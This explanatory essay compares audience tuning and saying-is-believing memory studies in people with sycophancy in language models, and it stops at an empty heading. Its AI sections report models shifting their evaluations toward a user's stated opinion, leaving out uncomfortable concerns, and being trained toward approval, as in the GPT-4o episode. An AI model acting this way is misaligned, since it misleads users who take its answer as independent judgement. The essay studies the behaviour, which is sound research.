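# Audience Tuning in People and User-Dependent Answers in Language Models

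## What does it mean to tune a message to an audience?

Audience tuning means adapting a message to what the speaker knows about the audience, such as how much its members know about the topic or whether they approve of it. Social psychologists have run experiments on it for decades, partly because people who slant a description to suit a listener sometimes come to remember what they described with the same slant. More recently, researchers have measured a behaviour that looks similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' answers move towards the opinion of the person asking.

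*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes a professor who believes that another professor in her department likes a new graduate student. When she tells this colleague how the student behaved in one of her classes, she is likely to describe the behaviour fairly favourably. She would probably describe it less favourably to a colleague who disliked the student. Suppose the student interrupted twice to question a proof. She could tell the first colleague that the student is sharp and isn't shy, and the second that the student won't let people finish, without inventing anything.

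A chatbot can be in much the same position. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) generated 450 short news items on policy questions, each designed to include evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning reading and to avoid loaded words. One item reports that after stricter air quality standards took effect, new project investments in renewable energy rose by 22% while manufacturers' compliance spending rose by 12%. Two users might paste in this item and ask for an opinion, one adding that they have lived in the county all their life and have seen what new regulations do to local businesses, and the other welcoming the rules. The model could lead with the compliance spending for the first user and the investment for the second, and still report every figure correctly to both.

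### Style, background and evaluation

A speaker can tune a message to an audience by changing its style, the amount of background it includes, or its substance, which is the evaluation it gives of the topic.

Style covers tone, wording and level of abstraction. Joshi and Wakslak (2013) found that speakers word a message more abstractly for larger audiences. The effect disappeared when the experimenters described a large audience as homogeneous, which suggests that people use abstract wording to connect with a mixed crowd. Background is what the listener already knows. Higgins (1992), in *Achieving 'Shared Reality' in the Communication Game*, says that speakers tailor a message to the audience's knowledge of the target (the person or thing that the message describes) and their attitude towards it. The usual advice to presenters, repeated in an EBSCO reference entry, is to balance basic and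 complex material so that experts do not get bored and laypeople do not get lost.

Adjusting style or background usually helps the listener, because it makes the same content easier to take in. If one listener got a long explanation and another got a short one, they could compare notes and would usually find nothing to disagree about. Adjusting an evaluation changes the content itself. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021), in *Shared Reality*, quote the kind of text psychologists use in these experiments, about a man named Michael who rarely changes his mind "even when it might well be better if he did". People who think their listener likes Michael tend to call him persistent, while those who think their listener dislikes him tend to call him stubborn. The two listeners would then disagree about Michael without knowing that the disagreement came from what the speaker had heard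 about them.

Tuning a description to the listener can make it less accurate. Michael's conduct is the same whoever is listening, so if the description changes with the listener's attitude, the change reflects something other than Michael. The listener also hears part of their own opinion repeated and may mistake it for a second opinion. This is a problem even when nobody can say whether "persistent" or "stubborn" is the better word.

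Evaluation can shift without open agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classifies the forms this takes in language models, including leaving out a relevant concern because it would be uncomfortable to raise, using hedged or "balanced" wording that steers the user to the conclusion they prefer, and expressing more or less confidence than the evidence warrants to match the user's own. Omission is easy to confuse with an adjustment for background, in which a speaker saves time by skipping what the listener already knows. The difference is the speaker's reason, and a speaker who skips something because the listener would not like to hear it has changed the message.

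*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) tested whether a reply's style can change while its evaluation stays the same. The study used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote replies that said the poster was in the wrong to make them more "receptive", meaning that they acknowledged the other person's perspective and looked for common ground but kept the verdict. The study's 200 participants saw originals and rewrites side by side. They rated the rewrites of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and expected the poster to be more likely to listen to them. For replies originally written by a model, which were already fairly receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points. The participants were bystanders giving their impressions, so the study does not establish that posters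 listen more, but it is evidence against treating a gentle tone as a fault in itself.

The same researchers also found that asking a model for a kinder tone can make its verdicts somewhat more lenient. They had models judge each conflict twice, once as the poster told it and once in a neutral third-person version, and scored how often the poster's own telling earned a milder verdict. A score of 0.5 means that neither version was favored. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.49. When the researchers simply told the models to be more receptive, a request about tone, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. The shift nearly vanished (0.48 and 0.50) when each model wrote its verdict before rewording it. Style and evaluation are therefore distinct, but an experimenter who wants to measure one has to hold the other fixed.

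### Who is the speaker in a chat?

In the human studies, the participant is the speaker. The experimenter gives the participant a text about Michael and asks for a description of him for another person. The experimenter explains that this person knows Michael, somewhat likes or dislikes him, and will try to identify him from the description. The participant writes the description, and the experimenter later tests the participant's memory.

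In studying tuning in a chat, we treat the model as the speaker and the user as the audience, even though the user writes first. The user's opening message contains information about the user's attitude, and the model can then tune its answer to that attitude.

| | Human experiment | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, who may tune | The participant | The model |
| Audience | A person who knows the target | The user |
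| Source of the audience's attitude | The experimenter | The user's own words, or a label such as "conservative" |
| Target | A person in a short text | Whatever the question is about |
| Message | The participant's description | The model's answer |
| Later measure | The participant's recall of the text | The model's later answers on the same topic |

The comparison between people and language models is imperfect. An experimenter can tell a participant that the listener dislikes Michael without giving a reason, but a user who states a view often argues for it, and a good argument should change the model's answer. A user may also reveal a view without stating it, so Fu and colleagues distinguish a stated opinion from an identity cue, a group label from which the model has to infer what the user thinks.

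Chats with language models also differ from the human studies in length. According to *How shared reality is created in interpersonal communication*, a review of the human work, most studies of shared reality (the experience of holding the same view of something as another person) cover only the speaker's initial message to an audience. Chats go on for many turns, and the user can object, repeat their opinion or press for a different answer.

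### What a language model is

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The computation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed during a chat. It also depends on the context window, the text the model can read as it produces its next words. In a chat, this contains the developer's instructions, everything the user has written and the model's earlier answers.

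The model receives a user's opinion as a few more words in the same text as the question. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) followed such an opinion through the network and found that a small number of components pick it up early and carry it to the end of the prompt, where it biases the answer the model then retrieves.

Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further on human preferences. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rewards approval, which, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out, is not necessarily the same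 as truth or helpfulness.

In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the change weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### What counts as sycophancy

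In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Research on language models mostly leaves out the motive. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* They treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume no intent, since experiments can rarely observe it. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is the tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones.

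Defining sycophancy as a departure from the true answer works for arithmetic but works badly for the air quality rules, where there is no agreed true answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead sets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a preference; the response moves towards the cue; and this shift compromises independent judgment or needed correction. Warmth or sincere agreement is not enough. The third condition is the hardest to check. A practical test is to ask the model the same question with and without the user's view, or with opposite views, and compare the answers. Sycophancy in this sense is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answer less accurate or different from the one it would give without the cue.

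Such a comparison directly detects user-dependent answers, meaning answers whose substance changes with who asks, or with the view the asker has stated, while the question stays the same. The term is more neutral than "sycophantic" because some of these answers are defensible. If a pharmacist writes that two drugs interact badly, a model that becomes more cautious may be giving sensible weight to an informed source. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal to count as sycophantic only the part of the shift that exceeds what a rational agent would make on the same evidence. They note that someone then has to determine what the rational shift would have been, which is difficult.

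Researchers are far from agreed on what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. Most counted open or subtle agreement with a user's position as sycophancy, but they were split over softened feedback and a deferential tone. The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on another, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice.

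Developers who have written down what they want from their models draw a line close to the one between style and evaluation. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allows a model to acknowledge a user's stance or empathise with it, but says the model "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user" (OpenAI, 2025). Facts should not vary with the phrasing of the question either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

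### Two claims about models

The comparison with people makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that models tune as people do: when the target stays the same but the information about the audience's attitude changes, the evaluation in the answer moves towards that attitude. The second is that tuning then changes the model's later answers, much as it changes people's memory in what psychologists call the saying-is-believing effect.

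People can tune a message to a listener without believing it. Echterhoff and colleagues describe speakers who express a listener's favourable view of someone out of politeness, without trusting the listener's judgment. Such speakers would not regard their message as a valid account of the person, so it should bias their memory less.

Models add a further complication because the user's opinion normally stays in the context window along with the model's answer to it. If a later answer leans the same way, either the opinion or the earlier answer could be the cause. Unlike a participant, who has to recall Michael from memory, a model may still have the original text, the user's view and its own description in its context.

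For a language model, "memory" and "belief" can therefore refer only to what we can measure in its outputs. We can test "memory" by checking whether the model's later description of the target differs depending on the answer it gave before. We can test "belief" by asking the question again, in the same chat or in a new one with the user's opinion removed, and checking which judgment the model gives.

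## What happens to people's memory after they tune a message?

Tuning a message can slant people's memory of the original information, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. The effect often appears even when an experimenter asks people to reproduce that information as exactly as they can. Most of the evidence comes from variations on a procedure that Higgins and Rholes published in 1978.

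### The standard experiment

Echterhoff and colleagues ran a typical version with 65 students at the University of Cologne, testing each one individually. The experimenter told them it was a study of communication. Each student had to describe Michael, without naming him, so that another volunteer, Armin, could supposedly pick him out from 30 other people.

For some students, the experimenter casually added that Armin knew Michael personally and seemed to like him. Other students heard that Armin did not seem to like him. The researchers assigned students to the two versions at random, so any systematic difference between the groups' descriptions should come from that remark.

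The student then read six short passages about Michael. In one, he has climbed Mt. McKinley, gone skydiving, kayaked down the Colorado rapids, raced in a demolition derby and driven a jet-powered boat although he knew little about boats. The passage ends, "He has been injured, and even risked death, a number of times." A reader could call this man adventurous or reckless. In another passage, Michael uses coupons, shops at sales and avoids giving to charity or lending to friends, which could make him thrifty or stingy. The researchers tested the passages on 40 other people to confirm that they were ambiguous. Because the passages lean neither way, a slant in the description is easy to detect.

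After writing the description, the student spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. The experimenter then told the student whether Armin had recognised Michael, because the memory bias depends partly on this feedback. Finally, the student wrote down as much of the original passages as possible, following the instruction to "try to use the exact words and sequence". This is called free recall because the student gets no prompts or multiple-choice options.

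Two coders who did not know what each student had heard about Armin rated the valence of every description and recall text from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). They compared each text with the original passages, scored the positive or negative distortions passage by passage, then gave an overall rating. The coders would probably rate part of a text above zero if the student recalled only that Michael loves a challenge and has climbed a famous mountain, and below zero if the student recalled only that he keeps getting hurt and drives boats he doesn't understand. They read the texts in random order, with at least five others between a student's description and recall, which made it harder for one rating to influence the other. Their ratings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 for descriptions and 0.89 for recall, and the researchers used the average.

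Descriptions averaged 1.00 when Armin supposedly liked Michael and −0.86 when he did not, a gap of 1.86 points. Among students who heard that Armin had recognised Michael, recall averaged 0.84 and −0.63 respectively, a gap of 1.47 points. The carry-over ratio, the gap in recall divided by the gap in descriptions, was therefore about 0.8. This ratio is approximate because the averages for descriptions also include students who later heard that Armin had failed.

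These averages do not establish that writing the description changed the students' memory, because the students knew Armin's view while reading about Michael, and that alone could have affected what they took in.

### Is it enough to know the audience's view?

Two studies from the 1950s suggested that it is. *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain* (Manis, Cornell and Moore, 1974) describes one of them, in which Zimmerman and Bauer (1956) sent an experimenter into classrooms. She introduced herself either as the representative of an organisation that wanted better pay for teachers or as a spokeswoman for taxpayers worried about government spending. She said her organisation would choose some students to speak at its next meeting, based on short speeches they would write the following week. In some classes she then read out statements supporting a rise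 in teachers' pay, and in others she read out statements opposing it.

When the students wrote down the statements straight away, their expected audience made no difference, but a week later they remembered statements in favour of a pay rise better if they expected to address people who wanted one. Schramm and Danielson (1958) found the same pattern with arguments for and against lowering the voting age.

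Manis and colleagues pointed out that the students in both studies believed they were preparing for a competition, and that the sponsor's bias was obvious. A student who wanted to win had good reason to concentrate on the arguments the sponsor would like and neglect the rest, so the results might reflect ordinary exam tactics.

Manis and colleagues ran their own experiment without the competition. They recruited 96 women students, who all favoured legalising marijuana, and played them a fairly neutral talk on the subject. Each student then had to summarise the talk, without warning, for a partner who supposedly had not heard it properly. Judges listened to the summaries and guessed how favourable the original talk had been. Among students who knew their partner's view from the start, the summaries for the two kinds of partner differed more as the delay before summarising grew from nothing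 to about 12 minutes. This suggests that people rely more on the audience's view as their own memory fades. But the researchers measured only how people slant a summary, and did not test whether giving it changes what they remember later.

They also counted the arguments on each side in every summary, and the count did not depend on the partner's view. The slant must therefore have been in something else, such as emphasis or wording. Anyone who only checked which facts a description of Michael contained could miss a similar slant, so the coders' overall ratings are useful.

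Higgins and Rholes separated the effect of knowing the audience's view from the effect of writing for the audience. Their participants read an essay about a man named Donald and learned that their audience liked or disliked him. Some then wrote a description of him, and others expected to write one but never did. Echterhoff and colleagues report that the memory bias disappeared in those who did not write, although they knew just as much about the audience. Those who did write showed the bias even when they first tried to recall the essay two weeks later.

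This result is the main reason to think that producing the message matters, but it does not hold for every audience. In *Effects of communication on social knowledge*, Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues (2007) compared a single addressee with a group of three who shared the same attitude. With one addressee, participants showed the bias only if they had written a message, but with three they showed it without writing anything. They also trusted the group's judgment more than the single person's. The audiences in the 1950s studies were organisations with a clear position, so the results of those studies may conflict less with those of Higgins and Rholes than they seem to.

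### Memory and opinion can come apart

Echterhoff and colleagues measured people's recall of the text about Michael because recall is less obviously connected with liking or disliking him than a rating is. Someone asked to rate Michael may realise that Armin's opinion has influenced them and adjust the rating. They are less likely to suspect that it has influenced their memory of a passage about coupons.

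In Todorov's *Communication effects on memory and judgment* (2002), participants described a person to someone who liked or disliked him, and the experimenter presented that attitude either subtly or blatantly. After the subtle version, participants' own judgments of the person moved towards the audience's attitude. In the blatant version, according to Echterhoff and colleagues, participants were explicitly told to describe the person in a way that fitted the audience's view, and their own judgments showed no bias. These participants had an obvious explanation for what they had written, and Todorov concluded that they used it to correct their opinion.

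Recall moved towards the audience's attitude in both versions. So did false recognition, in which people mistakenly identify personality traits as ones they have read about. Todorov's analysis suggested that participants in the blatant condition partly discounted their descriptions when remembering, but not enough to remove the bias. These participants could give a balanced opinion of Michael and still remember the evidence as closer to what they had written than it was.

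Other experiments cast doubt on the recall part of this result. *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier work in which people who tuned their message for a reward or out of politeness showed no memory bias. Its first experiment compares people who tuned to share the audience's view with people who tuned to comply with a blatant demand, and it reports the memory bias for the first group. If complying with an instruction always biased recall, the two groups should not have differed. It is therefore unsettled whether people still show the memory bias when they are explicitly told to tune.

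Opinion can also change without a corresponding change in memory. McGregor and Holmes (1999), in *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, had people tell a story about a conflict in a relationship. Two weeks later, the storytellers' impressions of who was to blame still leaned toward their story, even with memory bias neutralised, an effect that a test of recall alone would not have detected.

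Some changes of opinion are much more temporary. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people reported more moderate views when they expected to discuss an issue with someone who disagreed with them. When the experimenter called off the discussion, they tended to return to their earlier position. In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their opinions to a liberal or a conservative reported opinions closer to that person's. Those who didn't know their audience's views thought about the issue in more complex ways.

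A shift that disappears when the discussion is cancelled looks like preparation for an awkward conversation, since it gives an opponent less to attack and has no use once there is no opponent. The saying-is-believing effect, by contrast, appears after the message has been sent, in a test where the experimenter asks for accuracy, and it can still be present two weeks later. An answer given while people still expect to deal with the audience could reflect either one, so a researcher has to measure people again when they no longer expect to.

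### How solid is the effect?

The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size is uncertain. Echterhoff and colleagues list five earlier papers that replicated the effect, two of them (by Sedikides in 1990 and Todorov in 2002) without Higgins as an author. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* adds support from outside the standard procedure. People who wrote a slanted letter about a story later recalled the story with a slant.

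The reported effects are large. In the Cologne experiment, among students who heard that Armin had recognised Michael, recall differed by 1.23 standard deviations between the two audience conditions. Kopietz and colleagues found a difference of 1.24 standard deviations in a pilot study of 37 people. These participants learned the audience's attitude only after they had read about the target, so it could not have affected how they read the material.

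But these samples are small. Echterhoff and colleagues assumed an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations when they chose their sample size, which left roughly 16 students in each of the four groups. If the true effect were half that size, a comparison between two groups of 16 would detect it only a little over a third of the time. Small studies with statistically significant results also tend to overestimate the effect, because a modest difference would not have been significant in a sample that small. A replication with several hundred participants, and with its exclusions and analysis registered in advance, would give a better estimate than any of these experiments.

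Three newer papers from research groups in China and Japan make the evidence less dependent on Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators, though each has its own problems.

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication*, wrote passages about a "rich second-generation" student, a member of a group that many people in China regard as arrogant and wasteful. Three passages related to this stereotype and three were neutral. In the first experiment, the 39 participants tuned their descriptions of both kinds of passage, but their recall differed significantly between audiences only for the stereotype-related ones.

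The researchers concluded that stereotypes produce a stronger memory bias, but their data do not establish this. Recall of the neutral passages leaned in the same direction, and the difference in bias between the neutral and stereotype-related passages was not significant. In a second experiment with 80 participants, the bias for stereotype-related passages appeared only among people who had wanted to communicate with their audience. The researchers had removed 11 people whose stated willingness did not match their condition, which weakens the random assignment. The method section of the first experiment is also ambiguous, because it has participants "recall their original descriptions of the target person". If this means the messages they had written, and not the passages they had read, a slant in their answers would not be an error.

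Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, compared typing with talking face to face. They recruited 80 students in Tianjin and excluded ten who were highly suspicious of the set-up. Each participant described one person by typing and another face to face to an actor posing as a fellow participant. The actor could not speak during the description but could show agreement or disagreement with facial expressions and gestures. After each description, the participant did a three-minute filler task, heard that the listener had identified the right person, and then tried to recall the original text.

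Both descriptions and recall followed the listener's attitude. Yin and Liu also report that a negative listener had a stronger influence online and a positive one had a stronger influence face to face. They based this on how far each score was from zero, ignoring its sign. A simpler explanation of the original averages is that people were harsher when typing but followed the listener about as closely in both settings. Typed descriptions were less favourable than spoken ones by 0.8 to 0.9 points whichever attitude the listener had, and recall was less favourable by about 1.5 points, so the gap between positive and negative listeners hardly changed.

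| Experiment | People analysed | Gap in messages | Gap in recall | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echterhoff and colleagues, audience recognised the target | 65* | 1.86 | 1.47 | 0.79 |
| Ye, Zhao and colleagues, first experiment, stereotype-related passages | 39 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| Ye, Zhao and colleagues, first experiment, neutral passages | 39 | 1.88 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Yin and Liu, typed | 70 | 2.64 | 3.80 | 1.44 |
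| Yin and Liu, face to face | 70 | 2.75 | 3.76 | 1.37 |

*About half of these students received this feedback; the gap in messages is for all 65.

The ratios for Yin and Liu are odd. The gap in recall is around 40% larger than the gap in the messages, but it should be no larger if people's memory simply took on the slant of their own message. The difference in recall is also about four standard deviations, more than three times the difference in the Cologne experiment. Participants may have drawn on the listener's attitude directly as well as on what they had said, or the scoring may have exaggerated the differences. Either way, these figures are a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

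The clearest failure to find the effect is in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* (Liang, Lin and Souma, 2021). In this study, 57 students at a Japanese university wrote about a laptop for a group of six people who had supposedly rated it well or badly. Some students read that the six had similar hobbies and common goals, and others read that they had little in common. Among the 51 participants analyzed, the group's attitude had no overall effect on messages, recall or impressions. Participants who saw the group as a unit and trusted its judgment did tune their messages, and their impressions followed, but their recall still showed no effect.

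This is weaker evidence against the effect than it first appears. When Liang and colleagues asked participants to rate the audience's attitude to the laptop from 1 to 10, the average was 6.7 for the positive group and 5.3 for the negative one. Participants apparently thought the group that disliked the laptop was close to neutral. The Cologne students saw a much sharper contrast, rating Armin's attitude on a seven-point scale at 5.5 in one condition and 2.0 in the other. We shouldn't expect people to tune much to an attitude they barely noticed. The two coders also agreed less about recall (a correlation of 0.61) than about messages (0.81), which would make a small memory bias harder to detect. The finding about trusted, close-knit groups is uncertain too, because it depends on an interaction between three variables in a sample of 51.

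## Why do speakers come to remember what they said?

A student who describes Michael to someone who dislikes him may later remember him negatively. Psychologists have proposed that this happens because of the words the student chose, because of the facts the student went over while writing, or because the student came to accept the listener's view. The most useful way to tell these explanations apart has been to change something after the student has sent the description.

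### Labels, rehearsal and shared reality

Higgins and Rholes originally attributed the effect to labels. A student who calls Michael "stubborn" has summed up a paragraph about his behaviour in one word. When the student later tries to recall the paragraph, the word comes to mind more easily than the details, and the student reconstructs the details to fit it. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff point out in their 2021 review that, on this account, it shouldn't matter why the student chose the word.

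Pasupathi and colleagues (1998) emphasised rehearsal. They found that people remembered more of a film excerpt after recounting it to an attentive listener than to an inattentive one. People recall facts more easily when they have just gone over them, and someone writing about Michael for a person who likes him might go over the mountain climbing and skydiving but skip the injuries.

Memory research gives some reason to think that labels or rehearsal would be enough to cause the bias. The student wrote the description more recently than they read the passages. People also tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they read, and writing down a recollection is more like writing a description than like reading. For these reasons, Echterhoff and colleagues thought it far from obvious that anything could remove the bias once the student had written the description.

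Shared reality theory, which Higgins proposed in 1992 and later developed with Hardin, starts from the ambiguity of the passages. The student wants to know whether Michael is brave or careless but can't tell. Armin knows Michael, so the student describes him roughly as Armin sees him. If Armin seems to accept the description, the student begins to treat it as a fact about Michael rather than as Armin's opinion, and relies on it when trying to recall the passages.

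In 2009, Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine set out four conditions for a shared reality. People must believe that they and someone else have the same thoughts or feelings, not just that they behave alike. Those thoughts or feelings must be about the same thing. People must want the agreement in order to understand that thing (an epistemic motive) or to feel connected to the other person (a relational motive). They must also feel that they have connected. The agreement can be imaginary. For example, a new member of a research lab might think the existing members are arrogant and assume that another newcomer, who looks tense in meetings, agrees. Her sense of a shared reality lasts until the other newcomer explains that she is nervous because she idolises the existing members.

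Now suppose Armin fails to recognise Michael from the student's description. The student has already chosen the words and gone over the facts, so the explanations based on labels and rehearsal predict the usual slant in recall. Shared reality theory predicts a weaker slant or none, because Armin no longer looks like a reliable guide to Michael. (A user can do something similar in a chat by rejecting an answer that the model has already given.)

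### When the audience fails to recognise the target

The Cologne experiment with 65 students tested this. When the experimenter said that Armin had failed to recognise Michael, recall averaged 0.16 among students who thought Armin liked Michael and 0.00 among those who thought he didn't. That 0.16-point gap was significantly smaller than the 1.47-point gap among students who heard that Armin had recognised Michael (p < .05).

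The students had all written their descriptions under the same instructions before they heard this news, so labels and rehearsal can't account for the difference on their own. They may still be necessary, since people in Higgins and Rholes's experiment who never wrote a description showed no bias.

The correlations between individual descriptions and recall are less informative. Echterhoff and colleagues expected recall to follow the description more closely after success than after failure. The correlation was 0.63 after success and 0.49 after failure, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .22). A correlation could also arise without the description affecting memory, since a student who finds Michael charming will probably both describe and remember him warmly.

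The researchers saw another problem with telling speakers that Armin had failed. The news is a bit like a bad mark, and people tend to drop a response that didn't work. It might also put speakers in a bad mood, which can affect memory. The researchers therefore gave no feedback in their next experiment.

### Students and hairdressers

This time the researchers told half of the 66 participants, all university students, that Armin was a fellow student, and the other half that he was a trainee at a nearby school for hairdressers. In a pretest, students had felt less similar to the hairdressing trainees, and liked them less, than any other outside group the researchers tried. The participants who were told he was a trainee still tuned their descriptions to him. Although they received no feedback, 64 of the 66 participants assumed that Armin had recognised Michael.

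When Armin was a fellow student, participants' descriptions for him averaged 1.59 if he liked Michael and −1.62 if he didn't. When he was a hairdressing trainee, they averaged 1.59 and −0.65. Participants' later recall differed sharply with Armin's attitude when he was a fellow student (0.91 against −0.82), but not reliably when he was a hairdressing trainee (0.75 against 0.29).

The gap in descriptions was smaller for the hairdressing trainee than for the fellow student, though not significantly, and milder descriptions might bias memory less. The carry-over ratio adjusts for this by dividing the gap in memory by the gap in descriptions. It is 1.73/3.21, or about 0.54, for the fellow student and 0.46/2.24, or about 0.21, for the trainee, so a smaller share of the slant reached memory when the audience was an outsider.

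But nearly all of the difference came from participants whose audience disliked Michael. Those whose audience liked him recalled him almost as favourably after writing for a hairdressing trainee as after writing for a fellow student. If they had disregarded the trainee's opinion, we would expect their recall to be closer to neutral.

Before the recall test, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far one could trust Armin's judgment about other people. He averaged about 4.5 as a fellow student and about 3.9 as a hairdressing trainee. To check whether trust explained the weaker memory bias, Echterhoff and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of the audience's group on the bias passes through trust. Participants who trusted Armin more showed a larger bias, but the test of the whole path, from group to trust to bias, was only marginal (p = .09).

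The correlation between description and recall was 0.70 among the 19 people with high trust and 0.46 among the 12 with low trust. These groups were small, and the difference was not significant (p = .19). Mood did not differ between the audiences and did not predict the bias.

A third experiment, with 127 students, combined the two manipulations. Armin was either a fellow student or a hairdressing trainee, and he either recognised Michael or did not. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier experiments.

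| Audience and feedback | Gap in messages | Gap in recall | Carry-over ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fellow volunteer, recognised Michael | 1.86* | 1.47 | 0.79 |
| Experiment 1: fellow volunteer, failed | 1.86* | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Experiment 2: fellow student, no feedback | 3.21 | 1.73 | 0.54 |
| Experiment 2: hairdressing trainee, no feedback | 2.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3: fellow student, recognised Michael | 2.53* | 1.94 | 0.77 |
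| Experiment 3: fellow student, failed | 2.53* | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Experiment 3: hairdressing trainee, recognised Michael | 2.53* | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Experiment 3: hairdressing trainee, failed | 2.53* | 0.03 | 0.01 |

*Averaged over everyone in that experiment, so these ratios are approximate.

The effect of feedback replicated, with a stronger statistical result than in the original experiment (p < .01). Failure almost eliminated the memory bias for both audiences. Trust also fell after failure, which the researchers take as evidence against the "bad mark" explanation. This time the mediation test for trust was significant, though only just (p < .05). The correlation between description and recall was significantly higher among people who trusted Armin more (0.44) than among those who trusted him less (0.01).

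The effect of group membership replicated less clearly. The researchers say they replicated it because the bias was significant for the fellow student and not for the hairdressing trainee. But this pattern doesn't show that the two audiences differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant. The trust ratings don't fully match the recall results either. After hearing that Armin had recognised Michael, participants trusted the trainee at least as much as the fellow student (about 4.7 against 4.5), yet the gap in recall was less than half as large for the trainee. If that difference is real, something other than trust, as the researchers measured it, must have contributed.

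These experiments also count against two theories of how people's behaviour changes their opinions. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who have written a slanted description feel uncomfortable about it and reduce the discomfort by coming to believe it. Hearing that the description had failed should, if anything, have increased the discomfort and the bias, but the bias disappeared. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they think from what they have freely said. The students had written just as freely whether or not Armin later recognised Michael, so they should have drawn the same conclusion in both cases.

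They don't rule out a more mundane explanation. If Armin can't recognise Michael from a description, the description probably isn't very good. A student who has to reproduce the original passages would be sensible to rely on it less, and might also think less of Armin's judgment for getting it wrong.

### When the message goes to the wrong person

Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2013), in *Adjusting shared reality*, disrupted the relationship with the audience without suggesting that the description was poor. Participants wrote a message for a member of their own group, then learned that it had gone to an outsider by mistake. The memory bias disappeared, as it did in a further experiment where the unintended recipient belonged to the participant's own group.

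The mistake gave participants no reason to think that they had described the target badly or that the intended reader had changed their mind. They had also chosen their words and gone over the facts as usual. Labels, rehearsal and doubts about accuracy therefore do not explain this result, so it is better evidence for shared reality than the result from failure feedback.

The researchers also produced a bias where they would not normally expect one. Participants who wrote for an outsider showed no memory bias when the experimenter told them that the outsider had recognised the target, but they did when the outsider told them personally. The news was equally good evidence of an accurate description in both cases, so the personal contact seems to have made the difference.

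Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine had proposed another test of the same idea in 2009. After participants had written their descriptions, the experimenter would admit to having misinformed them about the audience's attitude. Participants would still hear that the audience had recognised the target. If the bias depends on believing that the audience shares the view in the message, it should shrink despite this feedback.

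### Tuning for money, for fun or on instructions

Experiments that Echterhoff and colleagues published in 2008 are evidence against labels as the cause of the bias, because people who slanted their descriptions more did not remember the target in a more slanted way. Some participants described the target under the usual instructions, some were paid for matching the audience's attitude, and some had to exaggerate for entertainment. In the figures that Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff reproduce, the gap between descriptions for the two kinds of audience was 2.1 points under the usual instructions, 4.2 with payment and 8.4 with entertainment. Only the participants who received the usual instructions showed the memory bias.

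They also trusted the audience's view and their own message more than the other participants did. Someone who calls Michael a maniac to get a laugh knows it isn't a fair description of him and has no reason to rely on it when asked what the passages said.

Kopietz and colleagues compared the usual procedure with an explicit instruction to describe Michael positively or negatively, matching the audience's attitude. The 156 participants learned that attitude and received any instruction either before or after reading about Michael. The instruction produced more slanted descriptions but, unlike the blatant version in Todorov's study, no significant memory bias. Without the instruction, recall differed by 0.95 standard deviations between participants with a positive audience and those with a negative one, and the timing made no detectable difference.

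The instructed participants' descriptions may still have influenced their memories. In the regression that Kopietz and colleagues report, people who wrote more positive descriptions than others with the same instruction also recalled Michael more positively (a standardised coefficient of 0.40). Among people whose descriptions were equally positive, those told to be positive recalled him less favourably than those told to be negative (−0.49). People's descriptions may have influenced their memories, and they may then have corrected for the instruction. The researchers rejected overcorrection as an explanation because the people who had slanted their descriptions most did not recall Michael in the opposite way, but that check could miss a partial correction. Alternatively, people's own liking for Michael may have influenced both what they wrote and what they recalled.

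### Does uncertainty matter?

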